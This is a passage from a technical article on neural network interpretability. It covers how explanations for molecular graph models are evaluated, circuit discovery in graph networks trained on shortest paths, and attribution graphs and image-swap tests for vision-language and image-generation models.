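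The test has an advantage over deletion because both networks are trained on whole molecules. However, it takes far more computing power, since every score requires training new networks. It also depends on the cause of the property staying the same across the groups.

More importantly, it doesn't measure what Nerini and colleagues want to measure. Suppose a network has learned to call heavy molecules toxic because most of the toxic ones in its training data were heavy. A faithful explanation would reveal this shortcut. But a second network trained to rely on the same shortcut would probably do badly on light molecules, so the explanation would get a low score. Pertinence would score the explanation well for showing what the first network used.

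The better test depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking a model before using it needs to see its shortcuts, so faithfulness matters most. The antibiotic researchers wanted to learn which substructures make a compound active, and an explanation that faithfully described a model's mistake would have led them to the wrong compounds.

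## Graphs: the circuit of a network that computes shortest paths

A rationale for an antibiotic identifies the atoms behind a high score, but it doesn't show what the network computed from them. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) note in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that most explanation methods for graphs have this limit. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) adapted circuit analysis to graph neural networks, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so with an automated search. Mishne, a co-author of both *MINAR* and the study of edge gradients described above, presents the two approaches as complementary in a talk, *From Explanations to Mechanisms* (2026).

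The researchers started with networks trained to compute shortest paths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm is a textbook method for this, so they knew what a correct circuit should do.

### Two steps of Bellman-Ford

The algorithm finds the distance from a source node to the other nodes of a graph whose edges have lengths. The first formula below is one step of the algorithm, and the second is one layer of the network:

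$$d_v^{(\ell+1)} = \min_{u \in \mathcal N(v)} \big\{ d_u^{(\ell)} + w_{uv} \big\}$$

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\; \min_{u \in \mathcal N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $d_v$ is the shortest distance found so far for node $v$, $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $h_v$ is the list of numbers that the network keeps for $v$. Each node counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so it can keep its current value. The functions $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small two-layer networks. The researchers built the minimum into the layer, so training only has to make $f_{\text{agg}}$ add its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ pass on the result.

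Suppose a graph has a source S and three other nodes, with edges S–A of length 5, S–B of length 2, A–B of length 1 and A–C of length 3. The source starts with a distance of 0, and the other nodes start with 1,000, which stands for "not reached yet".

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

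In the second step, A's distance falls from 5 to 3 because the route through B is shorter. The shortest route to C has length 6, but it uses three edges, so the algorithm needs a third step to find it. He and colleagues' network has two layers, so the right output for C is 8.

### The smallest possible circuit

In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a network of this design must carry out Bellman-Ford if it has few enough non-zero parameters and does well enough on a small set of training graphs. A two-layer network needs at least ten non-zero parameters, five for each layer: two to bring the distance and the edge length into $f_{\text{agg}}$, one in the second layer of $f_{\text{agg}}$, and one in each of the two layers of $f_{\text{up}}$.

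Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values to keep the number of non-zero parameters low, as in a sparse autoencoder. This reduced the test error from 0.288 to 0.006. He and colleagues used the same approach. Their training graphs had at most six nodes, and their 300 test graphs had up to 200. The theory predicted that a search of the network's 18,240 connections between neurons should find ten that matter.

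### Input attribution inside the network

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for circuit search in language models. It estimates the effect of patching every connection from two runs and one backward pass. Let $z_i$ be the activation of component $i$ on the real input, $z'_i$ its activation on an altered input, and $\mathcal L$ a loss computed from the model's output. The score of the connection from $i$ to $j$ is

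$$s_{ij} = (z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_j}.$$

For example, if $z_i$ is 2, $z'_i$ is 5 and the derivative is 0.1, the score is 0.3.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is essentially input times gradient with a reference input, but the scores go to connections inside the model instead of to words or pixels. Circuit search and feature attribution therefore share much of their mathematics, although surveys treat them as separate families.

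They also share a weakness, which is that a flat stretch can give an important connection a score of zero. Syed and colleagues found that their estimates agreed only weakly with the measured effects of patching in a small language model ($R^2 = 0.27$), although the method was better overall at recovering known circuits than an earlier, slower search. Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients and averaged the derivative over $m$ blends of the altered input $x'$ and the real input $x$:

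$$s_{ij}^{\text{IG}} = (z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_j}\right|_{\,x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this version found circuits at least as faithful as those from the simpler version, but it takes about $m$ times as long. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, and He and colleagues used 20.

### One neuron at every node

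A graph neural network applies the same neurons at every node. On the four-node graph, each connection therefore has four activations and four scores. He and colleagues take their average:

$$\bar s_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \mathcal L_v}{\partial z_j}\,(z'_{i,v} - z_{i,v})$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes in the graph, and $\mathcal L_v$ is the loss at node $v$. They then average the scores over many graphs and take the absolute value of the result. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the average, so the method could miss a connection that has opposite effects at different nodes.

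The altered graph has the same nodes and edges as the original, so every activation has a counterpart, as in the paired sentences about Mary and John. Only the numbers change: every edge length becomes 0, the source starts at 1,000 and all the other nodes start at 0. The two graphs are easy to blend because their features are numbers, but the blends can be odd. Halfway between the two, every node starts at 500, so there is no source.

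To build the circuit, the program takes the connection with the highest score and adds the best-scoring path from input to output that runs through it. It then repeats with the next connection. The result is always a connected network that can run by itself.

### Ten connections out of 18,240

The search found a circuit with exactly ten connections. The researchers measured its error with

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal G}\;\sum_{v} \left|1 - \frac{y_v}{\hat y_v}\right|,$$

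where $\mathcal G$ is the set of test graphs, $y_v$ is the true distance, $\hat y_v$ is the prediction and the inner sum covers the nodes within two steps of the source. The circuit scored 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. When the researchers removed the circuit and kept everything else, the error rose to about 21,871. The prediction is in the denominator, so the size of that number probably means that the remaining network's outputs were close to zero. For example, predicting 0.01 for a distance of 10 gives an error of 999.

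Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, contained circuits that did the same thing with different neurons. As with GPT-2's name task, the description of the algorithm is more stable than the list of components.

The attribution scores were not really necessary here, though. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten, because the penalty had already shrunk the others. The result still confirms that the method works on a problem with a known answer.

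Circuits from earlier in training were more informative. The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, when its circuit still had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 rounds and to ten by 3,000. It had used the extra connections, but the penalty gradually made them unnecessary.

In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes did not count as their own neighbours, so the network had to learn to compare a node's current distance $a$ with the best offer $b$ from its neighbours. The circuit had 17 connections, and the researchers worked out from its weights that it used

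$$\min(a, b) = b - \max(0,\, b - a).$$

If $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. Nobody built this comparison into the network, so finding it is better evidence for circuit analysis than finding an addition that the theory had predicted.

### A shortcut that the test graphs missed

He and colleagues then trained a network to do a second task as well, determining whether each node is reachable from the source within two steps. The standard method is breadth-first search, which ignores edge lengths. It marks the source, then repeatedly marks every neighbour of a marked node.

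*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) had given reason to expect the tasks to help each other. On graphs of 100 nodes, a network trained on both reachability and shortest paths identified the previous node on the shortest path 88.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a network trained without the reachability task.

He and colleagues' network got every reachability answer right on the test graphs. But its circuit had only 11 connections out of 18,432 and was almost identical to the one for distances. It had no separate breadth-first search. The reachability output was

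$$-0.2927\,n + 2.6463,$$

where $n$ is a neuron that represents the distance to the node. A positive result means "reachable". The result changes sign at $n = 2.6463 / 0.2927 \approx 9.04$, so the network calls a node reachable if its internal distance is below about 9.

Suppose the neuron stores the distance on its original scale. In the four-node graph, C has a distance of 8 after two steps, so the output is about 0.30, and the network correctly classifies C as reachable. If the edge A–C had a length of 5 instead of 3, the distance would be 10 and the output about −0.28. The network would classify C as unreachable, although the path still exists.

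Only a reachable node at a long enough distance would expose the shortcut, whatever the graph's size or shape. The test set contained graphs far larger than any in training, but they evidently had few or no such nodes. The cut-off may come from the training data, where most paths combined one length of at most 4 with another of at most 5, for a maximum distance of 9.

Scores on the edges of the input graph could not have revealed the shortcut. A breadth-first search needs the edges S–A and A–C to decide whether C is reachable within two steps, and the shortcut needs the same two edges, because C's distance stays at 1,000 if either is missing. An explanation that highlighted them would be faithful to the network, but it would look the same if the network used the correct method. Scoring an edge's length rather than its presence would give a clue, since length shouldn't matter for reachability,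 but it wouldn't reveal a threshold. The circuit shows both the rule and the kind of graph on which it should fail.

The circuit alone was right for 98.31% of nodes, compared with 100% for the full network and 81.98% for a baseline that calls every node reachable, so some of the other connections must correct the shortcut in a few cases. Testing the full network on graphs with long edges would show how often it makes the predicted mistake.

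### Seven algorithms in one network

For a harder case, the researchers trained one network on seven tasks, which shared a central part with 99,712 connections. They used the framework of *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a benchmark that tests learned algorithms on graphs much larger than the training graphs. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes.

| Algorithm | What the network has to find | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
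|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Previous node on a route with the fewest edges | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | Previous node when following each branch to its end | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra | Previous node on the shortest path | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | Previous node on the shortest path | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim | Previous node in the shortest tree that joins all nodes | 81.2% | 48.2% |
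| Articulation points | Nodes whose removal splits the graph | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | Edges whose removal splits the graph | 78.7% | 88.2% |

This network was less accurate and less sparse than the earlier ones. For most tasks, the attribution methods now found better circuits than ranking by weight. A simple alternative, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, often did better than edge attribution patching.

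To compare two circuits, He and colleagues divided the total weight of their shared connections by the total weight of all connections in either circuit. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, which all use edge lengths, overlapped strongly. So did the circuits for depth-first search and for finding articulation points and bridges, which is usually done with depth-first search. The researchers suggest that this overlap could explain why training on related tasks together helps.

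Some of the overlap may come from the experiment itself. For Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, the researchers altered the graphs in the same way, by removing the source marker, the edge lengths and the numbers that give each node a position. The altered graphs are also poorly suited to articulation points and bridges, which depend only on which nodes are connected. The alteration doesn't change those connections, so the scores may mostly reflect how the network uses the position numbers. He and colleagues acknowledge that changing the graph's structure might be better for such tasks.

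### What a molecular model would need

The clearest results come from tiny networks that the researchers had forced to be sparse, and in which they could look for a known algorithm. Language models can also be trained to be sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits in such models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. But the networks in the antibiotic study were not trained to be readable.

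In an ordinary graph neural network, single neurons may be the wrong unit to explain. Pertl and colleagues trained small networks to detect combinations of rings with three to six nodes. The networks had 16 numbers per node, more than enough to give each of the four ring sizes its own direction. Yet in 41% to 88% of runs, depending on the design, at least two ring sizes had almost the same direction. Rings are common in drug molecules, so a molecular model could easily have this problem.

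Sparse autoencoders might help separate such features. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied one to GraphCast, a large graph neural network that forecasts the weather, and found interpretable physical features.

Researchers would also need suitable pairs of molecules. Setting every edge length to zero is harmless in a distance problem, but removing the atom and bond types would leave something that is not a molecule. Replacing one atom with another that forms the same number of bonds, such as fluorine with chlorine, would be safer. That would test only the network's response to this substitution, so each chemical question would need its own set of pairs.

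The hardest requirement is a hypothesis about what the network computes. The nearest existing work on molecules uses a transformer that reads them as text. The notation marks a ring with a pair of matching digits, so cyclopentane is C1CCCC1. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, found an attention head that the model needs to close rings correctly. Without it, only 25% of the molecules the model generated were valid, compared with 90% when they removed a random head. A linear classifier could also predict from the activations, with 99% accuracy, how many more bonds an atom can form. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction the classifier used, the model gave more probability to double and triple bonds. They could look for these mechanisms because chemists already know the rules for rings and bonds, but there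 is no comparable rule for which molecules kill *S. aureus*.

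## Images with text: circuits and attribution in models that read both

A vision-language model reads images and text together. For example, a hospital could give one a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and ask whether the patient has pneumonia. Explanation methods usually treat the two inputs separately. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that this can hide whether the model used the X-ray at all.

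In Agarwal's example, a model diagnoses pneumonia although a clinician finds no sign of it in the X-ray. A heat map highlights the lungs, and a separate explanation of the notes highlights phrases such as "common cold". Both look reasonable, so the clinician may assume that the model used the X-ray, even if it relied only on words in the notes that often accompany a diagnosis of pneumonia.

Some attribution methods are less vulnerable to this than Agarwal suggests. If a model ignores the X-ray, every pixel's gradient is zero, and so is its integrated gradients score. If the model uses the X-ray very slightly, the scores are tiny, and the map misleads only if software rescales it to make the highest score look bright. Showing pixels and words on a common scale would prevent that, but it still wouldn't show interactions, such as a cloudy patch that matters only because the notes mention a fever.

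### Removing one input

Agarwal proposes removing one input and measuring how the explanation of the other changes. For a model that reads an X-ray and notes, replacing the X-ray with a blank image should change the scores for the words in the notes if the X-ray affects how the model uses them. The scores should stay the same if the model ignores the X-ray.

However, the words' scores can also stay the same when the X-ray matters a great deal. Suppose a model adds 3 points for a cloudy lung and 2 for the word "cough". Without the X-ray, the total falls from 5 to 2, but "cough" still gets 2. The test therefore shows whether the inputs interact, not whether the model uses each one.

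Agarwal's formula measures something else, the change in the explanation of the removed input itself. Let $f(x)$ be the output for both inputs, $x_{-m}$ the same inputs with input $m$ replaced by a neutral one, and $E_m$ the explanation of input $m$. The requirement is

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\, \Delta f_m - \beta_m, \qquad \Delta f_m = |f(x) - f(x_{-m})|, \quad \Delta E_m = \lVert E_m(x) - E_m(x_{-m}) \rVert,$$

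where the constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$ set how strict it is. This catches a heat map that hides the model's reliance on the X-ray, but not the misleading map in the pneumonia example. Suppose $\alpha_m = 1$ and $\beta_m = 0.1$. Removing the X-ray changes the probability of pneumonia by only 0.02, while the heat map, which had highlighted the lungs, changes by 0.8. Since 0.8 is greater than 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, the map passes. Agarwal writes that the explanation should barely change in such a case, but the formula would need an upper limit to enforce that.

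### Swapping the X-ray

The change in output, $\Delta f_m$, can show that a model ignored an X-ray without any explanation method, but the result depends on what replaces the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. When they replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise, the three vision-language models that normally used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. A correct "no" would therefore stay the same, which would wrongly suggest that the model had not used the X-ray.

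Lotfinia and colleagues also swapped in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should change if the second patient has the opposite status for the finding in question, and otherwise stay the same. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% |
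| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 0% | 0% | 55.3% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the status changed. Both were less accurate than a language model that never saw an X-ray. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, that language model scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma, the best vision-language model overall. Agarwal's concern is therefore justified, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. However, the swaps show only whether a model used the image and don't explain how it used it.

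### Reading graph inputs as words

Circuit analysis could show how, but Agarwal argues that it does not yet carry over to models with several kinds of input. The paper gives three reasons:

- The parts that process each input differ, so they have no common unit such as an attention head.
- The layers that merge the inputs entangle them, so changing one may have unpredictable effects.
- There is no analogue of circuits, because one input often influences another through pathways spread across the model.

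Agarwal's own experiment combined a graph neural network with the language model Phi-3.5. The graph network's output entered the language model as extra tokens, and the combined model learned to classify scientific papers in a citation network. Agarwal then applied the logit lens, which converts the running total $h_\ell$ after each layer into word probabilities with the model's final output matrix $W_U$:

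$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The words predicted by the logit lens changed from layer to layer for the text tokens, but hardly changed for the graph tokens and revealed little about them. Agarwal points out that graph tokens don't correspond to words, and that such models are usually not trained, as language models are, to predict the next token. The logit lens was therefore unlikely to work on graph tokens. Later tokens could still copy information from them through attention, so the result is weak evidence against circuits.

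### Curves and cars

Circuit analysis actually began with images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the convolutional image network InceptionV1. They read circuits directly from the weights between neurons. Leaving out a constant, the activation of a neuron at position $p$ is

$$a(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \sum_\delta W_j(\delta)\, a_j(p + \delta)\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over nearby positions, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The weights $W_j$ form a small grid, so a researcher can look at them as a picture.

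One neuron detected cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. If windows have a weight of 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels have the reverse, an upright car scores 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car scores −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

Other neurons detected curves in particular orientations. Each had positive weights, arranged in a curve, from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, and negative weights from detectors with the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand to match this account, and its neurons responded much like the originals to curves of many sizes and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence, because few of the circuits above have been described precisely enough to rebuild.

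The main obstacle was neurons with several meanings. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1's representation of cars was spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues denied that the neuron for cats and cars detected something the two had in common, though Cammarata, a co-author, has since taken the opposite view.

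### The move to language

The Circuits project, which produced this work, turned to language in 2021. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) links the change to excitement about large language models such as GPT-3, which drew many researchers away from vision. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that language models were coming into wide use and that their developers kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour after training.

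Neither account depends on text being easier to analyse. The transformer did have an advantage because its layers communicate through a running total, a feature Elhage and colleagues call very unusual among network designs. But they had much less success with feed-forward layers than with attention heads, and they studied only small models without feed-forward layers.

The available software then reinforced the move. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit paper for vision models, lists several open-source tools for language models and very few for vision. It also explains that language tools do not transfer directly because images are continuous rather than made of discrete tokens, and vision models are not usually trained to predict the next token.

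### An attribution graph with image inputs

Researchers were already looking for circuits in vision-language models when Agarwal's paper came out in June 2025. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (June 2025) is about mechanisms specific to each type of input. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (February 2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters. They used the same basic method as the studies of Claude's rhymes, with a separate transcoder for each layer, but had to change three things.

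The transcoders needed training data with images, so Yang and colleagues used 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. At every layer, these transcoders had a lower reconstruction error than ones trained only on text. But the researchers tested each set of transcoders on the kind of data it was trained on, so the mixed data may simply have been easier to reconstruct.

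Second, the graph needed image inputs. Gemma's image encoder cuts a picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 tokens, which enter the language model alongside the words. Each token becomes an input to the graph. Unlike words, the image tokens can attend to one another in both directions.

Third, people had to label features that respond to image tokens, which are much harder to interpret than words. To see which part of a picture a token represents, the researchers multiplied the encoder's attention weights across several layers. If token A gets half its information from B, and B got half of its information from C in the layer before, then C accounts for a quarter of the information in A. The resulting heat maps sometimes missed the relevant region. The circuit's labels therefore depend partly on attention maps, the kind of evidence that Jain and Wallace questioned.

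Labelling was also slow. Computing a graph took 20 minutes on one high-end processor, but collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours. To make the labels clearer, the researchers added 20 to 100 pictures related to the image under study, such as 30 of sea otters. This could bias the labels, because the top examples for a wet fur feature might then be mostly sea otters.

### Mars, sea otters and six fingers

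Given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", Gemma answers "Mars". In the graph, a general feature for planets leads to more specific ones and finally to a feature that represents both Mars's appearance and its name. Features for rockets and space shuttles are also active, although the picture contains neither.

A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins. A third represented the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. Yang and colleagues conclude that visual and verbal information stay largely separate until about layer 20 of 34. But a picture of an unfinished sum activated features for numerals in much earlier layers, so the two may combine sooner for simple content.

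The researchers also studied why Gemma said that a hand with six fingers had five. The graph linked the image to features for a hand and for the number five, and the score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits. The model seems to have recognised a hand and given the usual number instead of counting. The researchers found no feature for six objects in the graph and suspect that the image encoder had not passed on the number. But a graph shows only active features, so they can't rule out that Gemma received the information and didn't use it.

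To test the Mars circuit, Yang and colleagues suppressed its visual Mars features and switched on Earth features from another picture's graph. The later features and the output changed to Earth. They judged such interventions by eye and report no success rate. They ran the interventions on the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, whereas Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude itself. The swap shows that a visual feature can control a word in this version of Gemma, but not how reliably it does so.

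*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful control on the same Gemma model, in which questions such as "What is the capital of France?" were paired with an irrelevant photograph. The graphs had almost no links from the image to the answer, and deleting the highest-scoring image patches hardly changed the answer's probability. A single graph can therefore show that a model did not use an image, which is what Agarwal wanted from an explanation. The pneumonia case would be a harder test, because there the image is relevant but the model ignores it.

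Their other results were weaker. They tried to predict from the shape of the graph whether an answer was a hallucination, and got an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Only four of 40,960 features were active for just one word or word piece, but that standard is very strict, since a feature for dogs should also respond to "puppy".

### Tracing an image generator

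The best evidence from interventions comes from *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which studied FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in each block they traced, and gave each transcoder the current step as an input. Each graph explains one feature at one step, not the whole image.

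In graphs built for 20 image features at each of the four steps, the text supplied an average of 89.9% of the influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The image's low share at first is unsurprising because the image is still noise, but an intervention also supported the pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

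The graphs also helped correct an error: FLUX often draws a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. In the graph, text features that associate stop signs with red outweighed those for the requested colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose in different ways. An annotator judged 30 pictures for each of eight prompts without knowing which method had produced each picture.

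| How they chose the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

For colour, the graph outperformed the simpler co-activation method by 5.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the graph also destroyed fewer objects, and the same pattern appeared in two other image generators, where a vision-language model judged the pictures. But changing the features selected with the graph ruined all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry. The interventions also multiplied each feature's activation by −80, pushing it far outside its normal range.

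### The parts the graphs leave out

These results contradict Agarwal's claim that models with several kinds of input have no analogue of circuits. Gemma turns images into tokens that pass through the same layers as words, so the same kind of learned feature can represent either. FLUX has separate features for text and images, but researchers can still trace links between them and change the generated image by intervening on those features.

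Agarwal's other two objections hold up better, because the graphs leave out the difficult parts. Gemma's graph starts after the image encoder, so it can't show where the sixth finger was lost. The FLUX graphs exclude the 38 later blocks that process text and image as a single stream, the kind of merging layers Agarwal had in mind. For image features in FLUX, the active features in a simplified graph account for only 46% of the input being explained, and error terms account for another 30%.

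Both methods also freeze attention, so their graphs, like those for Claude, can't show why the model attended where it did. This gap is bigger for models that read both text and images, because the two influence each other through attention. The graphs therefore omit part of the interaction that Agarwal wanted explanations to capture.
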